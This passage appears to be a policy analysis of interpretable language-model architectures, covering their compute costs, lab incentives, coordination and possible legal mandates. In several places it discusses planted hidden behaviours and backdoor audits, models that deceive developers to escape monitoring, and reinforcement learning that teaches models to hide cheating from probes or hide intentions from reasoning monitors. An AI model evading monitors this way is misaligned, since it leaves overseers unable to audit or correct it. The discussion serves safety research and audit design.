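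Post-hoc interventions can also be hard to combine. Guide Labs points out that changing two directions at once may not produce the sum of their separate effects. In Steerling-8B, concepts' contributions add up in the last step, but the effects of changes inside the transformer before it may not, as in any other transformer.

It is still unclear how much simpler circuits are in readable designs. OpenAI's circuit for closing quotation marks has 12 nodes. Bushnaq and colleagues studied a similar task, closing an angle bracket, in their dense model. They found a circuit of 14 pieces using ordinary ablation and one of 158 when they required the circuit to resist attacks. These counts are not directly comparable with OpenAI's, because each piece of the dense model spans a whole weight matrix of at least about 590,000 entries, and the dense circuit explains only one prompt. But changing the test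 changed the count elevenfold in the same model, almost as much as the 16-fold difference OpenAI found between sparse and dense models.

### The missing experiment

None of these studies compares several interpretable designs with one another and with a dense model on the same practical task. Researchers could do this by training a weight-sparse model, a ParityTransformer, a bilinear model and a concept-module model with the same data and compute. They would then give each model a hidden behaviour and see how well separate teams could find it.

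The experiment would need two dense controls. One would use the same compute as the interpretable models, to measure how much capability they lose. The other would stop training at a loss similar to theirs, since a weaker model might be easier to audit only because it does less. A weight-sparse model might not learn the hidden behaviour with the same compute, so researchers would have to check that it had before the audit.

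Each team would have the same amount of time and would not know what the hidden behaviour was. Teams with dense models could use attribution graphs, weight decomposition or any other post-hoc tool. A team's score would depend on whether it found the trigger, predicted the model's response to new prompts and removed the behaviour without damaging other abilities. Some models should have no hidden behaviour, so that false alarms count against a method.

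Researchers have already run parts of this experiment. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues ran a backdoor test, and the ParityTransformer developers searched for the documents that taught a model to follow "deploy" with "confidential". In *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers*, a search using raw activations instead of readable features also found some of those documents. An audit should therefore include a team that uses no interpretability tools, to show whether either approach finds more than ordinary testing and search.

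## Whether a frontier lab could accept the cost

A lab that adopts an interpretable architecture can keep its compute budget and fall some months behind with a weaker model, or spend more on compute to keep up. The capability cost can therefore be expressed as a delay or as an amount of money. Labs already make decisions about release dates and compute budgets, so either figure is easier to judge than a compute multiplier.

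### The delay

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models on a single scale of capability. They estimated that better methods cut the training compute needed for a given capability about sixfold a year. At that rate, a lab with a fixed compute budget makes up for a multiplier m in

12 · ln(m)/ln(6) months

which is about 3 months for a multiplier of 1.5, 15 for 10 and 31 for 100.

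Labs' budgets also grow, which shortens the delay. On the same scale, the best models gain 0.55 units a year, and multiplying compute by e (about 2.7) adds 0.168 units. The frontier therefore moves as if compute grew by a factor of e^(0.55/0.168), or about 26, each year. Putting 26 in place of 6 gives the lag of a lab that adopts a readable design but otherwise improves as fast as the leaders:

| Design | Multiplier | Months at fixed compute | Months at the frontier's pace |
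|---|---|---|---|
| Bilinear MLPs and attention | 1.14 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Backpack, Prototype Transformer | 2 | 4.6 | 2.5 |
| ParityTransformer | 8–13 | 14–17 | 8–9 |
| Weight-sparse transformer | 100–1,000 | 31–46 | 17–25 |

A multiplier of 10 would have lowered GPT-5's score from 2.65 to about 2.26, close to the 2.28 scored by OpenAI's o1, which came out eight months before GPT-5. A multiplier of 1.5 would have left GPT-5 ahead of every earlier model. The ten best models in late 2025 were within about 0.2 units of each other, so a multiplier of 3.3 would have moved the leader to the bottom of that group.

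The sixfold rate is very uncertain. Ho and colleagues' estimates ranged from 1 to 50, depending on which family of models they used for calibration. At a rate of 50, better methods would make up for a multiplier of 10 in 7 months at fixed compute, while at 1 they never would. An older threefold estimate, cited in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), gives 25 months. A forum post, *catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, implies about 7 months, but one commenter objects that this result depends on models such as Grok 3, whose developers used a great deal of compute to make up for inefficient methods.

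Recent evidence favours the faster rates. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, writes that algorithmic progress has dominated capability growth in recent years. This supports the premise of the conversion but not the sixfold figure. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reports an outside analysis that found Anthropic develops AI about twice as quickly as a year ago. If methods alone improved at double the old pace, every figure in the fixed-compute column would halve. Outsiders can't check this because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative.

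Whether a frontier lab could accept the cost depends heavily on the period, as OpenAI's published losses show. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that loss on a fixed set of OpenAI's own code fell by 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has since fallen by 0.156 a year. At a loss of about 0.7, a multiplier of 1.5 corresponds to roughly 0.017 nats by the simple conversion. That is nine months of progress at the old rate and less than six weeks at the new one. Both durations are rough because the exponent behind the simple conversion comes from web text, but the sevenfold ratio between them doesn't depend on that exponent.

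The conversion also assumes that progress is equally fast at every scale, as Ho and colleagues say, and that new methods help readable models as much as ordinary ones. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, notes that many innovations do little in small models and more in large ones. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, provide some direct evidence on the second assumption. They trained small models with every combination of yearly model recipes and datasets from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. The two gains were mostly independent, so a readable design would probably keep the gain from data. It might lose some of the gain from recipes, which includes changes to activation functions and normalisation that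 a readable design could rule out. By this measure, a multiplier of 8 would cancel more than six years of published improvements to models.

### The price of a training run

Kaplan writes that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with under 10^26 operations. That figure includes reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). An H100 running at 40% of its peak speed would need about 70 million hours to perform 10^26 operations. At an assumed rent of $2.50 an hour, the run would cost about $175 million, not counting staff, experiments or failed attempts.

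If the multipliers held at that scale, a fully bilinear model would add about $25 million and a design with a multiplier of 2 would add $175 million. A ParityTransformer would add $1.2 billion to $2.1 billion, and a weight-sparse model $17 billion to $175 billion. These increases are compared with a dense model, and they would be larger compared with a mixture of experts.

The smaller sums are minor for a leading lab. Josh You reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. One $175 million run is less than 2% of that. Even the ParityTransformer's extra cost would fit within the budget.

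Delay is much more expensive than the extra training needed to avoid it. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, puts Anthropic's revenue for the quarter at $17 billion, about 47% more than in the quarter before. If revenue depended only on how good the models were, the lag of one and a half to three months from a multiplier of 1.5 would have cost the company $3 billion to $5 billion that quarter. It could have avoided that lag by spending about $90 million more on the training run. Revenue also depends on price, sales and habit, so the true loss could be much smaller, but it could also be larger if customers left for a rival. Positions can change quickly. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to a reported $65 billion by the end of July, overtaking OpenAI's, according to You and Bye (2026) in *An update on AI's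 most important number*.

A lab that can get the chips would therefore rather buy compute than wait, but chips are scarce. The Chinese news site 钛媒体, in *Anthropic第三季度算力及基础设施支出达99亿美元，占营收58%*, reports that Anthropic's third-quarter spending included $5 billion of short-term compute, which cost significantly more than the same capacity under long contracts. A lab would have to buy the extra compute for a readable model at the higher price or take it from AI research, for which Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource".

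### Why a tax on inference weighs more

Training a model takes about three times as much compute per token as running it. Once a model has processed three times as many tokens for users as it was trained on, serving it has used about as much compute as training it. If serving a popular model eventually uses nine times its training compute, doubling the training compute raises the total by 10%, while doubling the compute per token served raises it by 90%.

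Labs already accept inefficient training to save on inference. Patel and Han say developers train frontier models on up to 100 times the amount of data that would make the best use of training compute, because a smaller model trained for longer is cheaper to run.

This practice makes the ParityTransformer less attractive than it first appears. It is only slightly slower per token than a dense model of the same size, and most of its multiplier of 8 comes from extra training tokens, which don't add to the compute needed in service. But by the scaling formula that Besiroglu and colleagues fitted, a dense model with 320 million parameters could match the 1.3-billion-parameter ParityTransformer with about a fifth of the compute per token. If the developer trained the dense model on the same 20 billion tokens as the ParityTransformer, about 155 million parameters would be enough, and the ParityTransformer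 would need roughly ten times as much compute per token. This last comparison is the closest to what labs do.

The estimate that weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute covers both training and use. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* calls dense models "fundamentally more efficient to deploy". Steerling-8B's concept module adds about 3% to the compute per token, which would hardly matter to a frontier lab.

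A 10% rise in Anthropic's total compute bill would have added about $1 billion to its costs in the third quarter, when its operating loss was $567 million. An unusual architecture could also miss some of the gains from better serving software. Li estimates in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. The remaining factor of about 1.8 reflects better use of each chip.

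### Costs the multiplier leaves out

Labs have spent years writing code for standard transformers. A new architecture needs its own code, and until someone writes it, the theoretical FLOP count is a poor guide to training speed. Before other researchers rewrote its code, the Kolmogorov-Arnold Transformer trained more than 100 times more slowly than its FLOP count implied. Engineers at a large lab could do such work quickly, but at the sixfold rate, spending three months on it would delay a model as much as a multiplier of about 1.6 would.

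Large runs also fail in ways that small ones don't. Patel and Han argue that the main value of recent architectural work was to make larger runs possible by keeping training stable and fitting it into memory. Developers of a readable design would have to repeat much of that work. In a mild example, Steerling-8B needed extra training, roughly a tenth of the run, to restore its lost accuracy. If a design had a one in four chance of ruining a run, a lab would need an average of 1/0.75 runs to get one success, which would add a third to the cost and, more seriously, sometimes add months.

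A lab could reduce this risk cheaply by training a dense model and a readable one with 10^24 FLOPs each. At the prices above, each run would cost about $1.75 million, or $3.5 million for both, and the pair would test the multiplier at about 6,000 times the scale of the largest ParityTransformer.

Reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model tries tasks and learns from its successes, is harder to allow for. Pretraining loss doesn't measure its effects, as Kaplan points out, and neither do the multipliers. The omission is serious because later training can account for most of a model's progress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar pretraining losses although OpenAI released them almost three years apart, so nearly all the progress between them came from later training. A readable model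 might gain more or less than a dense one at this stage. If it needs more compute for inference, it would also need more for reinforcement learning, which consists largely of generating text.

The readable parts may also not survive reinforcement learning. It rewards results, so if an unlabelled channel is the easiest way to get them, the model will learn to use it. This is a realistic worry, because even ordinary instruction training nearly doubled the overlap between Steerling-8B's known and unknown concepts. A developer might have to keep penalising such changes throughout reinforcement learning, and nobody has measured how that would affect capability.

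### What labs have accepted

Labs sometimes give up capability or time for safety. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (September 2026) that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because it fell short in alignment tests. GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November. A one-month delay corresponds to a multiplier of about 1.2 at the sixfold rate, or 1.3 at the frontier's pace. Anthropic has postponed a pretraining run to January 2027, according to a comment by Vladimir Nesov under backslashN's post.

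Moonshot, a Chinese lab, removed cyberattack material from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, still above its predecessor's 33%. Moonshot gave up only part of one dangerous ability, whereas an interpretable architecture would make a model somewhat worse at everything, including what customers pay for.

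The nearest precedent concerns reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. OpenAI's *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025) found that penalising a model for stating bad intentions could teach it to hide them and misbehave anyway. The paper suggests that developers may have to accept a "monitorability tax" by not training on the written reasoning, even when doing so would improve the model. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes another form of the tax. A smaller model that reasons for longer can match a larger one and be easier to monitor, but it uses more inference compute.

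Researchers from several labs, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, applied the idea to architecture in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025). They asked developers to consider whether a new design would keep reasoning readable, since a model that reasoned in vectors instead of words would leave nothing to monitor. Labs could accept this request much more easily than a ParityTransformer, because they would be keeping readability they already have, and the written reasoning improves performance.

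The labs speak more cautiously about interpretable architectures. OpenAI calls its sparse models a "very ambitious bet" and a complement to post-hoc analysis of dense networks. Anthropic turned from architectural changes to post-hoc tools in 2023, and Google developed the Spark Transformer's sparse neurons for efficiency. None of the three appears to have committed to building a commercial model with an interpretable architecture.

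Competition limits what any frontier lab will do alone. The Next Web reported in November 2026 that critics of Anthropic had cited its decision that February to drop its unilateral commitments to pause. A company that will not commit to a unilateral pause is unlikely to accept an eight-month lag on its own, especially for a design whose safety benefit nobody has shown in a large model. The record suggests that a lab might accept a multiplier of 1.1 to 1.3 on its main models, particularly if it applied mostly to training. A multiplier of 3 would lose it the lead, and it probably could not accept one of 8 or more without some outside change.

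An interpretable design could change this calculation by preventing delays. If it let OpenAI find and repair the fault in a model like GPT-6.1 Astra instead of shelving it, the month saved would offset a multiplier of about 1.2. No interpretable design has yet prevented such a delay.

### Partial adoption

A lab could make its flagship partly readable by adopting only the changes that require little extra compute, such as bilinear MLPs, ReLU inside experts or a concept module. If their effects were independent, bilinear MLPs at 1.13 and a module at 1.03 would give a combined multiplier of about 1.16, or one month at fixed compute. The module's figure covers only its added computation, and nobody has tested the combination. The benefits would also be modest. The algebra in each MLP layer would be simpler and the last step would be readable, but most of the reasoning leading up to it would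 stay as obscure as before.

A lab could also build a separate interpretable model for narrow, high-stakes work, since even a large cost multiplier is affordable on a small model. A training run of 10^22 FLOPs is enough for a dense model with about 9 billion parameters and would cost about $17,500 at the assumed prices. An equally capable weight-sparse model would cost 100 to 1,000 times as much, or $1.75 million to $17.5 million. It would also use as much compute per token as a dense model with at least 900 billion parameters. That is tolerable for a system that reviews a few thousand decisions a day, but not for a public chatbot. Interpretability is a bigger obstacle than money, because the OpenAI team could not keep its models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. The work would also have to be simple enough for a model that is years behind the frontier.

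The third possibility is a readable copy of the flagship for researchers only, which avoids the extra cost of serving a readable model to users. A ParityTransformer that matched a dense model trained with 10^24 FLOPs would cost $14 million to $23 million, and a weight-sparse model at the level of GPT-3 would cost about $50 million to $530 million. A lab could train the copy on the flagship's data and look for what it had learned from that data, much as the ParityTransformer's developers searched for the documents behind a planted phrase. But the copy is a different network, so it may reach the same answers by other means, and it won't share behaviors that the flagship learned in reinforcement learning unless it goes through the same process. Bridges like OpenAI's address the first problem, but so far only in two hand-picked examples.

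For a lab acting alone, an interpretable copy of its main model is the most plausible use of an expensive design, since it costs money but causes no delay. It also provides the weakest assurance, because it leaves the model people rely on uninterpreted.

### How coordination changes the answer

Much of the disadvantage of a readable design comes from falling behind other labs. If every leading lab accepted the same multiplier, they would all reach a given capability later, but none would lose its place. The models would still be more expensive to serve, but labs could pass on some of that expense through higher prices without losing customers to a rival with a cheaper dense model.

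The agreement would have to include most of the labs near the frontier. On the index in Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, released in September 2025, scored about the same as a model OpenAI had released five months earlier. Five months of progress at the frontier's pace corresponds to a multiplier of about 4. If American labs had adopted such a design while Alibaba kept its own, Alibaba would have closed the gap.

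Labs have begun to discuss common limits. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), proposed using pretraining loss as a shared measure of progress in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. In a passage quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026), he suggests that developers commit not to cross certain limits until their ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a concrete milestone. He expects monitoring of written reasoning to become less reliable, and gives finding a successor to it as an example of such a milestone. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, supports the idea, according to Mowshowitz.

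Such a limit would favour readable designs, because a lab waiting at a fixed loss could no longer use extra compute to train a larger model and would have it available for other uses. With eight times the compute it needs to reach the limit, the lab could train a ParityTransformer to the same loss and be no less capable than its rivals by that measure. Readability would also have commercial value, since a lab that helped reach the milestone would help end the wait. Loss needs refining as a measure, however. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens than OpenAI's, which lowers their loss per token, and Kaplan objects that loss doesn't account for reinforcement learning.

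A limit on compute would have the opposite effect. If each lab could use only a fixed amount to improve its models, a readable design with a multiplier of 8 would leave it with the equivalent of an eighth of its allowance. Exemptions could soften this. *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) proposes a definition that lets companies use their remaining compute for safety work. A small readable copy for study might qualify, but a readable flagship probably would not, because Westover and Sheffield would rather count harmless work as capabilities research than let real capabilities research escape the limit.

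Any agreement also has to withstand cheating, which a high multiplier makes more rewarding. If the agreed design has a multiplier of 8, a lab that secretly trains a dense model can match the others with an eighth of the compute, and a smaller run is easier to hide. Better methods reduce the compute needed further each year, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* concludes that inspectors would have to monitor a growing share of the world's compute to catch such a run. With a multiplier of 1.2, a secret dense run would save only a sixth of the compute, which is hardly worth the risk of discovery.

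## What evidence would justify a mandate

A law could make every leading developer adopt an interpretable design at once and accept the loss in capability, which no lab is likely to do alone. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on advanced AI, but none prescribes an architecture.

### What current laws require

| Law | Applies from | Covers | Main transparency duties |
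|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | 2 August 2026 | Certain AI systems, including those that generate text or images | Inform users; mark AI-generated content |
| EU AI Act, Article 13 | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system | High-risk systems | Let the organisations using a system interpret its output |
| California SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | Frontier developers, mainly large ones | Publish a safety framework; report serious incidents within 15 days |
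| New York RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | The same | Publish a safety framework; report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois SB 315 | 1 January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 2028 | The same | As in New York, plus an annual independent audit |

The EU's rules for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring and lending, come closest to requiring interpretability. The European Commission's *Article 13* requires providers to make these systems transparent enough for deployers, the organisations that use them, to interpret the output and use it appropriately. This duty doesn't extend to the computation behind the output. For example, a bank could correctly read a score of 0.8 as an 80% chance of repayment without knowing how the model arrived at it. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 72* goes further by calling for designs that let deployers understand how a system works,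 but recitals guide the interpretation of a law and don't create duties.

The European Commission's *Article 86* also gives a person harmed by certain high-risk decisions the right to an explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. The deployer, which often did not build the model, must provide the explanation.

The EU delayed its duties for high-risk AI systems in July 2026, and *Article 13* on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives the new dates. The EU's rules for general-purpose models already apply. *Annex XI* on the same site requires developers of these models to document the architecture, the number of parameters and the reasons for their key design choices. A regulator could therefore learn why a lab chose a dense transformer, but could not use this rule to require a different architecture.

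The three American state laws all define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, and they put the heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. California's law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), requires these developers to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, the bill sets no particular standards for what they disclose. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* imposes similar duties and requires faster reporting.

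Illinois was the first state to require outside audits of frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor checks whether a developer has complied with the law, including by following the framework the developer wrote. An auditor could do this without understanding anything about the model's internal computation.

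All three states require developers to report a model that deceives them to escape monitoring, if this materially raises catastrophic risk. Catching such deception is one of the best reasons to want a readable model. But the laws require a report only after the developer has discovered the deception, and they let the developer decide how hard to look and with what tools.

### Reasons for refusing credit

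American lending rules show how a duty to explain decisions can influence the choice of model without prescribing one. A lender that refuses an application must give the main reasons. Under the regulation, quoted in America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*, it is not enough to tell applicants that they failed to reach a qualifying score. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official interpretation adds that the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored.

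A lender with a points-based scorecard can meet this duty easily. Suppose an applicant gets 10 of 50 points for payment history, 5 of 30 for length of residence and 30 of 40 for income. The applicant lost the most points on payment history (40) and length of residence (25), so those are the main reasons for refusal. A neural network may not provide such a ranking. If it refuses only people who have both missed payments and a short residence, changing either fact would reverse the decision, and different methods can give the two facts different weights. The duty therefore gives lenders a reason to prefer models whose factors are easy to rank.

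The rule that lenders must give specific reasons for rejecting an applicant requires only a weak form of interpretability. A lender may write "length of residence" without explaining how or why it counted against the applicant, so an opaque model could comply if a post-hoc tool named the right factors. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) confirmed that the rule applies to lenders using complex algorithms. The CFPB withdrew that guidance in May 2025 but did not repeal the regulation. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) had also told lenders not to rely on the CFPB's sample checklist of reasons when those reasons were inaccurate.

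### Rudin's argument for a mandate

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin thought a duty to explain opaque models was not enough. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), she considered banning them from certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performs as well.

Her argument has two parts. The first is that a post-hoc explanation cannot be completely faithful to the model, because if it were, people could use the explanation and discard the model. An explanation that matches the model 90% of the time is wrong in a tenth of cases, and the person affected may not know which ones.

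Another argument for a mandate is that opaque models often perform no better than interpretable ones. COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts have used to predict reoffending, can use more than 100 factors. Rudin described a list of three rules based on age, sex and previous offences that predicted rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS. She argued that when many models fit a dataset about equally well, at least one of them is likely to be simple enough to understand. A developer should therefore have to look for that simpler model.

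Most of Rudin's evidence came from tabular data, where each column already has a meaning, such as age or number of offences. Language models have to form their own features from words. She also discussed image classifiers that compare parts of a picture with learned examples, but classifying images is a much narrower task than predicting general text.

The first part of her argument applies to language models better than the second. Post-hoc reconstructions do leave out much of the models' computation. But designs that strictly limit superposition have not matched dense models at equal compute, so a rule that applied only when an interpretable model performed as well as a dense one would currently prohibit very little at the frontier.

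The phrase "as well" in Rudin's condition is also ambiguous for models that improve with compute. A weight-sparse transformer can match a small dense model, but only with at least 100 times as much compute. It would meet the condition only if the law allowed the extra compute. A mandate for frontier models would therefore have to state the largest increase in compute that developers must accept.

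### Why competition might require a law

The competition argument starts from the possibility that labs all prefer readable models but still build opaque ones. Suppose two labs with opaque designs each earn 10. Switching to a readable design costs a lab 1, and the lab loses another 4 to its rival if the rival stays opaque. Each switch also makes AI safer, which is worth 1 to each lab.

If neither lab adopts the interpretable design, each gets 10. If both do, each gets 10 − 1 + 2 = 11. If only one does, it gets 10 − 1 − 4 + 1 = 6 and its rival gets 10 + 4 + 1 = 15. Each lab does better with the dense design whatever the other chooses, so both end up with 10 instead of 11. A law requiring both labs to adopt the interpretable design could solve this problem.

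The result depends on the assumed safety benefit. If each adoption were worth 0.4 instead of 1, each lab would get 9.8 under a mandate, less than without one, and only a benefit to the rest of society could justify the law. Competition explains why labs might not voluntarily adopt a worthwhile design, but it isn't evidence that any particular design is worthwhile.

Penalties would also need to be much larger than those in current state laws. Illinois can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A multiplier of 2 would add about $175 million to a training run of 10^26 operations, so a lab could save a great deal by breaking the rule and paying the fine.

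### Design rules and outcome rules

A design rule specifies how a model must be built, such as with an MLP that has at most eight active neurons. Such rules can become outdated. A legislature that required softmax linear units in 2022 would have mandated a design that Anthropic moved away from the following year.

A compute threshold can become outdated quickly. According to Kaplan, Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than the 10^26 operations that define a frontier model in the state laws. California's Department of Technology must review that definition every year, starting by January 2027. The threshold also puts interpretable designs at a disadvantage if they need more compute. A dense model trained with 2 × 10^25 operations falls below it, but an equally capable ParityTransformer that needed 8 times as much compute would use 1.6 × 10^26 operations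 and be covered.

A design rule also encourages firms to comply with its wording as cheaply as possible. If the law required only that named concepts contribute to each prediction, a lab could add a concept module to a dense transformer for about 3% more compute and leave the hidden computation in earlier layers unchanged. The cheapest designs usually restrict superposition least, so competition would push labs towards the compliant designs that reveal least about how the model works.

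An outcome rule specifies the result instead. For example, it might require that independent auditors find at least 80% of the flaws planted in a copy of the model. A lab could comply by using either a readable architecture or a dense model with better post-hoc tools, so lawmakers would not have to predict which will work. However, the rule's value would depend on the quality of its test, and labs would have a strong incentive to prepare for that test.

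The EU combines the two approaches for high-risk systems. The law states the goal, and standards bodies work out technical ways to meet it, which they can revise without new legislation. Writing the standards takes time. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the regulation that postponed the high-risk duties, acknowledges that late standards helped make compliance more burdensome than expected.

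Foreign developers are a problem for both kinds of rule. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* explains that the AI Act reaches foreign companies that sell in the EU, and New York's law covers models that operate even partly in the state. A mandate with similar reach could protect local firms from foreign competitors in their home market, but it could not stop those competitors from using dense models elsewhere. If it applied only to models on sale, a domestic lab could also sell a readable model while using a stronger dense one for its own research, where much of the risk may lie.

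### Evidence for a frontier mandate

A mandate for frontier models should depend on five kinds of evidence, none of which exists yet for any interpretable design. A rule that required an outcome instead of a particular architecture would need less evidence about how much capability any one architecture sacrifices, because labs could choose the least burdensome way to comply. But it would depend even more on reliable measurement.

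Evidence for a mandate should show that auditors can find planted flaws in the readable model that they miss in a dense model with the best post-hoc tools. The controlled audit proposed earlier would test this if it were large enough. If auditors found 50% of flaws in the dense model and 80% in the readable one, researchers would need about 40 independent audits of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. With only ten audits of each, they could easily miss it.

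The flaws should vary in kind and origin, because a flaw planted with brief extra training may leave traces that a naturally acquired one does not. The evidence would count against a mandate if detection rates were equal for the readable and dense models, if the readable model's advantage disappeared against an equally weak dense model, or if false alarms increased enough to cancel the benefit.

**Forecasting the compute multiplier.** Developers should publish a predicted compute multiplier, with an interval, before a large run. They should then check it near frontier compute against the best ordinary model available, probably a mixture of experts. At a loss of 2 nats, multipliers of 1.5 and 2 correspond to losses only about 0.036 nats apart by the simple conversion, so a forecast would have to be accurate to within about 0.02 nats to tell them apart. Guide Labs' better forecast for Steerling-8B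 was off by 0.11 nats.

The comparison should continue after reinforcement learning. A multiplier above the published interval, or one that kept rising with each larger run, would count against a mandate. If researchers correctly predicted a high multiplier, lawmakers would still have to decide whether the safety benefit justified it.

The readable parts of a model have to stay informative under reinforcement learning, even when the model gains by hiding something. Researchers could train a model on tasks where cheating earns a reward, and penalise it whenever a set of probes detects cheating in its readable parts. They would then check for the same behaviour with a second set of probes that wasn't used in training.

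Suppose both sets of probes detected 80% of cheating at the start. If the model learned to cheat less, both sets should still detect about 80% of the remaining cases. If it kept cheating and both rates fell to 10%, it would have learned to move the evidence elsewhere. That would count heavily against a mandate, because the model would look safer as it became harder to audit. A fall in only the first set's detection rate would be less damaging, but it would show that regulators must keep some probes secret. OpenAI has found that models can hide their intentions when training penalises them for writing those intentions down.

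**Measuring compliance.** Inspectors must be able to tell a readable model from one that only appears readable. Researchers could test this by giving several teams both kinds, including some with deliberately hidden side channels, and checking whether the teams identify the ones that only appear readable and whether their judgments agree. Automated explanation scores and Steerling-8B's concept contribution metric would make poor legal standards, because a model can score well on either without being readable.

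Even a fairly good test could lead to as many false accusations as correct ones. Suppose 10 of 100 models are fakes, and an inspection flags 90% of fakes and 10% of genuine models. It would flag nine of each. A mandate would be premature if inspectors regularly passed fakes, disagreed about the same model or needed months for each inspection. Inspectors would also need access to the weights. Illinois auditors can see whatever they reasonably need to check compliance with the current law, but that law sets no readability standard.

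To justify a mandate, a readable design should reduce risk more than other safety work with the same resources. If a readable model takes 8 times as much training compute as an equally capable dense model, seven eighths of that compute goes to readability. A fair experiment would give one team the readable model and another team the dense model and the saved compute, which it could use for red-teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour), monitoring and post-hoc analysis.

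The dense team would start with a large advantage. Training autoencoders for every layer takes about 1% of the compute used to train the model, by the earlier rough estimate, so the team's spare compute would be enough to do this about 700 times. Repeating it that often would be of little use, and the team might run out of skilled people before it ran out of compute. If the dense team found as many flaws as the other team, or prevented more harm after release, lawmakers would do better to require spending on safety work and let labs choose their architecture.

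Waiting for all this evidence has risks too. Someone who thinks an undetected deceptive model could soon cause a catastrophe might reasonably accept a poor cost forecast, or a multiplier that others consider too high. The tests of auditing and compliance would be harder to waive, because a mandate that didn't help auditors find flaws, or that nobody could enforce, would make models more expensive without making them safer.

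### Weaker measures

A disclosure rule needs the least evidence to justify it. Rudin suggested a milder rule that would require organisations introducing opaque models to report how accurate interpretable ones are. For frontier labs, the equivalent would be to train a readable model and a dense one on the same data and publish the multiplier. At the prices assumed earlier, two runs of 10^22 FLOPs would cost about $35,000.

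New York might be able to introduce such a requirement without a new law. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that a state office can make rules under the RAISE Act. That power may not extend this far, however. In the EU, labs could include the multiplier in the documented reasons for their design choices. The main weakness is that a lab opposed to regulation could tune the readable model carelessly and report an inflated multiplier. Outside researchers would need the code and settings to check the result.

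Public funding would avoid that conflict of interest and could produce much of the missing evidence. Training one dense model and three readable ones at each of four scales (10^22, 10^23, 10^24 and 10^25 FLOPs) would cost about $78 million in computing, before staff, failed runs and audits. That is a large research grant, but less than half the assumed price of one 10^26 FLOP run. SB 53 also set up a consortium to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster, according to AGORA's summary of the law. Such a cluster could run the smaller experiments. Funding could not make a lab adopt a successful design, but it would give legislators much better evidence.

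Procurement rules would create customers for readable models. A benefits agency could pay more for a system whose bidder had passed an audit that used planted flaws. If the requirement proved useless, the agency could drop it when the contract ended, so mistakes would be easier to correct than in a general law. The effect on frontier labs would probably be small unless governments bought a large share of their services, and an agency without expert auditors could pay for a model that only looks readable.

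Mandates for narrow uses have the strongest support today, because Rudin's evidence applies directly to decisions about credit or bail that rely on tabular data. A regulator could require an interpretable model unless the developer showed that an opaque model made fewer errors on new cases by an agreed margin. With that exception, the rule would not force people to accept worse decisions for the sake of a clearer explanation.

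Such a mandate would become harder to apply if firms used language models for the same decisions, for example to screen job applications. Firms could instead have the language model extract facts, such as years of experience, and use a scorecard to make the decision. The extraction would remain opaque, but a person could check each fact against the application and see exactly how it affected the result.
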